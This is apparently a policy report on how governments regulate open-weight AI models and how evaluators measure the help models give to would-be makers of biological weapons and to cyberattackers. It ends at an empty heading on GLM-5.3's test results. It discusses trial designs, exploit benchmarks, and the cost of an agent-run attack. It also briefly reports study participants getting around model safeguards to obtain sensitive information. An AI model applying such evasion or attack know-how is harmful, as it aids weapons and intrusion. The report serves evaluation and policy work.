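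The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled exports of some closed model weights but excluded published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The rule used a training compute threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A developer whose model exceeded it could therefore avoid the control by publishing the weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. An interim rule issued on 15 November 2026, mainly about remote use of advanced chips, formally rescinds it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

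The administration also has a voluntary safety review for AI models but has published little about it. MacCarthy reported in August 2026 that the review apparently left out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. He wants them included. His best example is Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1. A testing company's mistake let it reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy asks why publishing them should exempt the newer model from the same testing.

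A review of an open-weight model can test a modified version of it, as Tse and colleagues recommend. This answers the objection that testing is pointless because a bad actor will use a version without the safeguards. MacCarthy's answer, that people can also remove safeguards from hosted models by fine-tuning or distillation, is true but weaker.

Several proposals in Congress would give tests more force. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and authority to override state AI laws. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act in the House so that it would override only weaker state laws and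 would expand the reporting of safety incidents. They also report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lawmakers in both parties support compulsory risk frameworks for the most advanced models, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

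If officials could block models, good tests would be far more valuable because a bad result could stop a release. Missed dangers and false alarms would also be more serious. Lawmakers would need to decide whether officials should judge a model with or without its safeguards. For open-weight models, that decision could matter more than the score required to pass.

Other American proposals concern where a model comes from. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. An article in Lawfare mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. In November two groups of House Republicans published a report on American companies' dependence on those models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, thinks the report's account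 of the security risks is vague, because it warns of growing dangers that ordinary security tests might not detect. If no available test can detect a danger, a company can't use testing to decide which models to avoid, and has to trust the developer or limit what the model can access. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

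Some proposals would reward developers for openness. The most detailed is the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. Leading American developers want legal protection from antitrust law, known as a safe harbour, so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute would grant it to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone trying to copy the company's best products. The Manhattan Institute believes that such models exist but that the range is narrow. Researchers can check this by comparing the usefulness and danger of candidate models with those of the best Chinese releases. If no model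 met all the conditions, companies would have nothing to publish under the proposal.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars, paid only on delivery, to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. It would also give secure American open-weight models preference in some government purchasing and encourage the leading companies to sell the right to distil their models. Both this plan and the safe harbour would need safety standards that developers could not meet by adding safeguards users can easily remove.

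No experiment can determine whether model weights count as speech under the US First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says the answer is unclear but thinks any licensing system should include protections for speech regardless.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and basic information about the model's design and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Bateman and colleagues note that the Act uses some parts of the established definition of open-source software and omits or contradicts others.

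The exemption does not cover models with what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold but well below the American one.

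A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the estimate does not depend on how skilled the testers are. But training compute does not directly measure what a model can do to help an attacker. The Act partly allows for this by letting a developer argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, so evidence about a particular model can change which rules apply. The Act does not specify any test result that would prohibit a developer from publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues consider current governance frameworks poorly equipped for the risks of open weights.

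### China's draft export controls

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks many people misread Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech encouraging "open source and openness" as a commitment to open weights, because Xi also called for security and control. The government could have stopped Chinese companies from publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so Webster infers that officials did not consider those releases an unacceptable risk. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet so closely.

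On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three conditions:

- training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
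- it ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure, such as overall performance, a specialised ability or the amount of use it gets.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3, had exceeded the size threshold.

China's proposed export controls are milder than they first appear. Technology that is already public would fall outside them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December. So would websites and APIs that give foreigners access to a model, according to a Reuters report cited in Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The ministry has suggested automatic licences for open-source releases,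 but Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warns companies not to treat this as an exemption already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before licensing model weights abroad. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the announcement as Beijing's way of showing that it could cut off the supply.

The conditions for large models are based on size, cost and rank, and none of them measures danger directly. ChinaTalk points out that a developer could design a model with just under 2 trillion parameters, and that leaderboards rank models differently. Ten models will always meet a top-ten rule, however harmless or dangerous they are. These conditions make more sense as a way of protecting valuable technology, which ChinaTalk considers their main purpose. A trial showing that a model helped novices build weapons would not change whether the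 model needed a licence, although it might affect whether officials granted one.

Other parts of the draft do depend on what a system can be used for. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a proposed ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code, evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure, if it meets set technical thresholds. The draft would also require a licence for AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities. Tests of cyber ability could therefore determine how the Chinese government classifies a system.

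Export controls on openly published models also have critics outside China. An article in Just Security argues that American controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access while doing little about foreign risks or domestic misuse. It recommends deciding model by model instead, which would require much better evidence about each model.

### What the research agendas ask for

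Four groups have published lists of questions that researchers should work on. The lists have different purposes, so a question that does little to inform release decisions may still be worth asking for another reason.

Bateman and colleagues wrote theirs after the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, brought together people from AI companies, universities and civil society in April 2024. The eighteen signatories include Elizabeth Seger and Irene Solaiman. They agreed that there was no compelling evidence that any major company had yet published a model it clearly should not have, and listed seventeen open questions. Four of these could readily change a release decision:

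- how much the publication of weights affects a model's benefits and harms;
- what better evaluations would accomplish;
- how well developers monitor models and enforce their rules after release;
- which other measures could reduce the risks.

Monitoring for misuse is one of the main advantages claimed for hosted models, but Bateman and colleagues say there is little public information about how common or effective it is. This question deserves more attention than it gets, because a government has less reason to prefer hosting if developers rarely catch misuse on their own services.

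Most of the other questions are institutional, such as how to divide responsibility between companies and governments, how to involve the public, and how rich countries should work with poorer ones. The answers affect who makes a decision and whether people accept it, but a technical study cannot settle these questions. Another question is whether everyone should agree on a single classification of harms. Bateman and colleagues acknowledge that several good classifications already exist and have not produced agreement, so one more is unlikely to change a decision.

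*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) covers AI governance as a whole. It organises technical problems by what people want to govern (data, computing power, models or their deployment) and by what they need to do, such as assess a system or verify a claim about it. Verification matters most for the rules described above. A regulator can enforce a threshold of 10^25 operations only if it can check how much computing a company used. It also needs to know that the model a company publishes is the one testers examined.

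The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates existing measures using the best guesses of the institute's technical staff. It singles out removing harmful material from training data, and audits in which testers have full access to the model and can modify it. The worked case helps explain why the two go well together. Filtering the data makes the model less likely to be dangerous, and if it reduced that chance from 20% to 5%, the expected value of publishing without a test would rise from −10 to +5. An audit with full access should catch more of the dangerous models that remain.

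The Institute is less hopeful about research on model provenance, or where a model came from. It thinks that better methods would be useful, but that the main obstacle is getting download sites to adopt them. A government that wants to trace models might therefore gain more from an agreement with a download site such as Hugging Face than from better methods.

The agenda from Casper and colleagues is the most closely related to release decisions. Its sixteen problems fall into five groups, each with at least one question whose answer could affect such a decision.

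| Group of problems | An answer that would change a decision | What someone could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filtering leaves a model unable to help with a particular harm, even when users give it relevant documents | Publish the filtered version |
| Training against tampering | Undoing a safeguard costs more than likely attackers can afford | Publish a model that would otherwise stay hosted |
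| Tests under tampering | A small set of attacks reveals nearly everything that a much larger set would | Require the tests by law at a reasonable cost |
| Staged deployment | Outsiders cannot reconstruct the part of a model that stays on the developer's servers | Offer users part of the model before deciding on full release |
| Tracing models | Investigators can reliably link a harmful copy to the original | Hold back or redesign the next release |

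Some of the sixteen are much less likely to affect decisions about the largest models soon. For example, Casper and colleagues ask whether developers could release encrypted models that work only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, so they would have to improve by a factor of tens of thousands to handle Kimi K3. A modest advance would interest cryptographers but wouldn't give Moonshot AI a new way to release Kimi K3.

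Researchers can also study a useful question but measure the answer in the wrong units. Papers on tamper resistance often count the steps of further training that a safeguard survives. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how much money, time and skill an attacker would need to remove the safeguard, and whether the attacker could find suitable training data.

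Bateman and colleagues found that experts disagree about how much improved evaluations would help. Some hope they will show when a model is approaching a danger zone. Others expect people to keep arguing about where that zone begins, and to fall back on simpler rules, such as acting early against great harms even when the science is uncertain. Developers and governments can reduce this problem by deciding before a test which results would lead them to publish, delay or withhold a model. They would still argue about the threshold, but without knowing whose model would fail it.

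## Measuring whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Researchers can't directly test whether an AI model helps people make a biological weapon, because that would mean letting people try to make one. They use safer substitutes. They give models virology exams, ask volunteers to write attack plans that nobody will carry out, give people biology problems to solve at a computer, and watch beginners handle harmless materials in a laboratory. Substitutes that more closely resemble a real attack generally take longer and cost more.

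Leading models have outscored most specialists on a written virology test since 2025. But in a laboratory trial that year, beginners who could use several leading models did no better at the main task than beginners who had only the internet. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how much to rely on each kind of result.

### From exam questions to laboratory work

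| Kind of evidence | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer test | A model answers specialist questions on its own | Whether the model has relevant knowledge | Whether a person could get that knowledge out of the model and use it |
| Written planning task | People write a plan with or without a model, and experts grade it | Whether the model improves plans | Whether the planners could carry them out |
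| Computer-based biology task | People or AI agents do design and analysis that real projects need | Whether the model helps with the digital part of the work | Work with living material |
| Laboratory trial | People attempt harmless versions of relevant procedures | Whether advice on a screen leads to results at the bench | Obtaining dangerous materials, setting up a laboratory, avoiding the police and releasing the weapon |

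The best-known exam, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialisms.

Open-weight models now do well on it too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the American company's first open-weight model, Beam, compares 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions that don't need images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no others. Beam scored 52%, Kimi K3 50.5% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 56.4%, against 21.1% for human experts. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, Beam came first with 61%, and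 all 13 models beat the expert reference score of 31%.

Reflection AI judged Beam's release by its marginal risk and rated its effect on biological weapons as "Limited", meaning no material change compared with similar open-weight models. The scores support that comparison fairly well, since Beam seems to provide little information that a Kimi K3 user couldn't already find. But they are poor evidence of how much either model would help someone in a laboratory, as the company acknowledges.

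### Absolute and relative uplift

An uplift trial compares p0, the share of people who succeed without the model, with p1, the share who succeed with it. The absolute uplift is p1 − p0, and the relative uplift is p1 / p0. If 2% of novices complete a project using a search engine and 6% complete it when they also have the model, the absolute uplift is 4 percentage points and the relative uplift is 3.

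Both figures depend on how the researchers set up the trial. The first row of this table repeats the example, and each other row changes one thing. All the numbers are invented.

| Trial | p0 | p1 | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with eight weeks, compared with a search engine | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3 |
| Trained biologists instead of novices | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |
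| Control group also has an older open-weight model | 5% | 6% | 1 point | 1.2 |
| Six months instead of eight weeks | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |
| Model refuses many of the requests | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 1.5 |

The model triples the novices' success rate and raises the biologists' by only half, even though it adds 4 percentage points for novices and 20 for biologists. Absolute uplift is more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. If 100 novices and 10 biologists tried, the model would add four successes among the novices and two among the biologists. Relative uplift can look dramatic when success is very rare, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is a relative uplift of 4 but means only three more successes per thousand people.

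Uplift can also be negative if a model wastes people's time or misleads them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

It is hard to keep the control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, warns that search engines now include AI, that participants may use a commercial chatbot after hours, and that participants who know each other may share what they learn. Any of these could raise p0 and make a model look less helpful than it is.

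### Planning trials

The first controlled studies of biological planning date from early 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, compared teams that planned an attack using the internet with teams that also had a language model from the summer of 2023. RAND concluded that such models "did not measurably change the risk". The difference in how workable the plans were had a p-value of 0.64, so a gap at least that large would appear about 64% of the time if the models made no difference. However, with 15 teams in total, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

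OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people at about student level. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. They answered five written tasks, and specialists who didn't know who had used GPT-4 graded the answers for accuracy out of 10. GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made, though it notes that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant.

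The study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the safeguards, so it doesn't show that experts benefit more than students. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safety mechanisms.

Walsh (2024) thought both studies were too limited to be definitive and should be treated as guides to better research. Los Alamos National Laboratory later began working with OpenAI to study how newer models might help non-experts, and noted that the earlier experiments had covered only written tasks.

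Developers have since run planning trials to decide whether their own models have crossed a danger threshold. Zhang and colleagues report that people using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models did notably better on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists relative uplifts of 2.53 and 1.70 for Anthropic in a table of earlier trials. Trials of this kind have had as few as 8 to 10 participants, so the figures are imprecise. OpenAI's executives relied on expectation as well as measurement, predicting in June 2025 that some successors to o3 would reach the company's high-risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025).

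Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, found that the companies' safety frameworks have similar requirements for crossing a threshold. The users must be non-experts, the model must give expert-level instruction, and its help must let them produce and use a weapon reliably. They tried to turn these requirements into a test. They recruited people with some relevant education but no degree in the field (for biology, at least one university-level course) and gave each a fictional attacker's background and goal. One group planned with a model from the start, another used only a search engine, and a third planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with a model on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

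The model sometimes gave instructions that graders rated as highly as an expert teacher's, but the trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, not biological ones. The comparison between the first and second days is the weaker part of the design. Nobody spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from having more time.

### Biology problems at a computer

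Biologists now do much of their work on computers, including designing DNA sequences and writing instructions for laboratory robots. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between having AI models and only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each worked under only one of these conditions.

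Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI models as without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants using the models also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

Models working alone often did better than the people using them. A novice can do well on problems like these by copying the model's answer, and some participants made the answer worse. Copying is uplift if an attacker needs the answer to such a problem, but it doesn't show that the novice learned to do biology.

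AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a series of steps, further reduce the need for a human helper in this kind of work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that agents matched or exceeded experts at practical molecular biology tasks done on a computer. The tasks include programming a liquid-handling robot, and the researchers checked one of the tasks in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

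*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of whether this help carries over to physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

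Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They all had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

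The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 once it came out in August. The companies' safety filters were off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main endpoint was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group achieved this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The absolute uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from −9.9 to +6.9. Hong and colleagues also report the relative uplift for each task.

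| Task | Relative uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks (main endpoint) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. However, the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which weakens this evidence. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of its members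 reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, the researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on another typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. This estimate is for a single hypothetical task, not for making a virus from start to finish, and its upper limit matches the main endpoint's only by coincidence.

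A post-hoc estimate deserves less weight than a planned one because researchers can choose the analysis after seeing the data. Even so, the progress through the intermediate steps also suggests some benefit, and a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

### Why a null result does not show that AI adds nothing

A trial can miss a real effect if it has too few participants or too few successes. Hong and colleagues assumed when planning their trial that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from 6.6% to about 12.4%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

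Suppose researchers want to detect a rise from 6% to 12%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people they need in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.09 × 0.91) + 0.84 × √(0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88)]² / (0.12 − 0.06)² ≈ 356.

The 1.96 comes from the accepted rate of false alarms, the 0.84 comes from the desired power, and the 0.09 is the average of the two success rates. The trial would need about 712 people, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues' trial. A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and is the kind they used, would need about 280 people in each group. Trials must be much larger when successes are rarer, and detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% with the two-sided test would take about 2,300 people in each group.

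The trial is somewhat reassuring because it makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. But it doesn't rule out six extra successes for every 100 people who try, which would be serious if many people tried.

### Why the studies disagree

One study found a relative uplift of 4.16 at a computer, while the other found no clear uplift in the laboratory. Both used largely the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the gap. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A model can answer an exam question by itself, but in the laboratory a person has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. Participants in both groups of Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. About 40% of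 those in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

A study's results also depend on what it measures. OpenAI's 2024 study measured points on a ten-point scale, Amazon's measured experts' ratings of plans, and Hong's main endpoint gave no credit for completing only two of the three core tasks. A model that helps everyone make a little progress will look useful by the first two measures but not by the third.

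Model generation probably matters when comparing the 2024 studies with those from 2025 and 2026. But the early studies were so small that they could have missed a moderate effect even if they had used the same models as the later ones, so their null results do not conflict with later findings of uplift.

### Do the trials test the right models, people and skills?

Laboratory trials lag behind the release of new models. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is probably more capable than most of the models the participants used, so the trial's null result is a poor reason to publish a model like K3. The trial still helps interpret cheaper tests, because it shows that models can beat experts in an exam without giving beginners a large advantage in the laboratory.

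Critics also argue that novices are the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, while experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In Hong's trial, prior experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped, but all the participants were close to beginners. Novices still matter because there are so many of them. For a very large open-weight model, though, the most likely attackers are people with money and some training, so a trial that excludes them could miss most of the risk.

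Including trained people also reduces the number of participants a study needs, because they are more likely to succeed at the task. To detect a relative uplift of 1.5, researchers need about 97 people in each group if 40% of the control group succeed, but about 1,200 in each group if only 6% do.

The objection about tacit skill is harder to judge. Some laboratory abilities, such as noticing that cells look unhealthy, come from practice and are difficult to put into words. OpenAI found in 2024 that dangerous information was already easy to find online, and concluded that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to hold attackers back. If that is right, a better chatbot would give attackers little extra help.

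Hong's trial only partly supports this view. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends heavily on practice, but more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI appeared to help most clearly there. Assembling DNA went badly because it required analysis of genetic sequences, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Better models could correct those mistakes even if people's practical skills didn't improve, and *ABC-Bench* suggests that agents have become good at related work. Lack of practical skill will probably remain an obstacle for novices, but this trial is not strong evidence that it will keep AI's contribution small.

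### A trial that could change a release decision

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's work, rather than aim for statistical power or a formal test. Its reason is that regulators do not currently need a single go/no-go answer. Detailed description is valuable, especially for finding where people get stuck, but a developer about to publish a model's weights does face a go/no-go decision.

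The most useful trial for deciding whether to publish a new model's weights would randomly assign people to two groups. Both groups would have the internet and the best open-weight model already available, but only one would have the new model, so the trial would measure what publication would add. Testers would first remove the new model's safeguards and elicit as much capability from it as they could.

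Most participants should have some biological training, and a separate group should be novices. Both groups would attempt harmless laboratory work, and the researchers would record which intermediate steps they completed as well as whether they succeeded in the end. A developer that filtered biology out of its training data could use the same trial to see whether the filtering made the model less helpful.

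Before the trial, the developer or regulator would set the largest absolute uplift it was willing to accept. It would then publish the weights only if the upper end of the confidence interval fell below that limit. A trial that was too small would produce a wide interval and fail to clear the model, so nobody could mistake a lack of data for safety. Hong's main result would pass a limit of 10 percentage points and fail a limit of 5, although the trial tested novices and compared AI with the internet alone. Someone who thinks the burden of proof belongs with those who want restrictions would instead withhold the weights only if the lower end of the interval exceeded the limit.

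Such a trial would need about 376 people in each group if 40% of the control group succeeded and the limit were an increase of 10 percentage points. That would give the researchers an 80% chance of showing, with a 95% confidence interval, that a model with no effect on success is within the limit. A stricter limit would require more people, but biological defence is slow, which is a reason to choose one. The developer could save money by starting with exams and computer-based tasks, and going on to the laboratory only if the new model did clearly better on them than the open-weight models people already have.

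The trial would also have to finish before the developer released the weights. The developer could offer the model as a hosted service with safeguards while the trial ran, much as Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3. Z.ai's two-week delay would have been too short for an eight-week laboratory trial.

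## Measuring what AI adds to cyberattacks

A cyberattack takes place almost entirely on computers, so an AI agent can do much of the work alone, whereas someone who wants to grow a virus has to handle the cells themselves. The main tests of cyber ability therefore give the task to an agent without a human, which makes them much quicker than a laboratory trial. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) produced their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) while Moonshot was still preparing to publish the model's weights.

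Z.ai has tested its model GLM-5.3, and so have CAISI, Anthropic and the security firm Irregular. Their results range from nearly level with a leading American model to far behind it, largely because the tests measured different things.

### What to count when an agent does the work

Comparing people's success rates with and without a model is less informative when an agent does the work and the person only types a request. Suppose a novice could never break into a web browser unaided, and an agent manages it in one attempt out of eight. The uplift is 12.5 percentage points per attempt, but the novice can start another fifty attempts the same morning. An expert who could do the job by hand might succeed no more often with the agent but still save weeks of work.

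It is more useful to ask how much money, time and human attention each completed attack takes. If an attempt costs c in computing, needs h hours of attention worth w an hour, and succeeds with probability s, the average cost of a success is

(c + w × h) / s.

In an invented example, each attempt by an AI agent uses $20 of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention at $90 an hour, and one attempt in eight succeeds. The average cost per success is then ($20 + $30) × 8 = $400. At the same hourly rate, an expert who needs 40 hours to do the job by hand costs $3,600. If the agent needs attention only once, at the start, its average cost per success falls to 8 × $20 + $30 = $190.

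A low success rate is therefore less reassuring here than in a laboratory. An agent can test whether an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) works by trying it on a private copy of the software. On a live network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. If each failure carries a 30% chance that they notice and lock the attacker out for good, an agent with a one-in-eight chance of success per attempt will eventually get in only about 32% of the time, even with unlimited attempts.

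Uplift in cyberattacks also depends on what people can do without the model. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that, without Anthropic's Mythos models, researchers can already find many of the flaws those models find. Finding the same flaws more cheaply would still count as uplift.

### The main instruments

**Narrow tasks** test one skill at a time. UK AISI has 95 of them at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On the hardest set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, Digital Today reports. GPT-5.5 took just over ten minutes to solve one problem that might take an expert about 12 hours. However, these tasks are all designed to be solvable,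 while a real target may have no usable flaw.

CyberGym uses real software instead. Its 1,507 tasks are built around known flaws, so a high score shows that a model can deal with a flaw somebody has already found. Finding new flaws involves much more sorting through crashes. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) highlights a result from the CyberGym paper, in which manual checks of 759 crashes confirmed only nine zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers). That is about one for every 84 crashes, and the benchmark score doesn't account for the human work of checking them.

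**Exploit-building benchmarks** test steps beyond those CyberGym covers. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn 16 flags, from reaching the flawed code and crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

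Attackers are in a similar position whenever a company has published a patch that some of its customers haven't installed. But they also have to deliver the exploit to a victim and get it past the other protections around V8, and ExploitBench doesn't test either step.

**Simulated networks** test whether a model can sustain an attack. UK AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step break-in at a company, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. When UK AISI published those results, no model had completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system.

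A small drop in a model's reliability at each step can greatly reduce its chance of completing a long attack. If a model succeeded at each of 32 steps 98% of the time and could not retry, it would finish 52% of the time. At 95% per step, it would finish only 19% of the time. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, performed like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only like the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. This compounding of failures over many steps may explain the difference.

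A simulated network is still easier to attack than a real one in some ways. Its designers have built in a route to the goal, and an agent doesn't need to avoid detection unless they have also included a defender that reacts.

In **expert sessions**, security researchers use a model to look for unreported flaws in widely used software. The software is real, so a success is hard to dismiss. However, a skilled person has chosen where to look, and the researchers can't calculate a success rate unless they also count the sessions that found nothing.

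### What the tests of GLM-5.3 found

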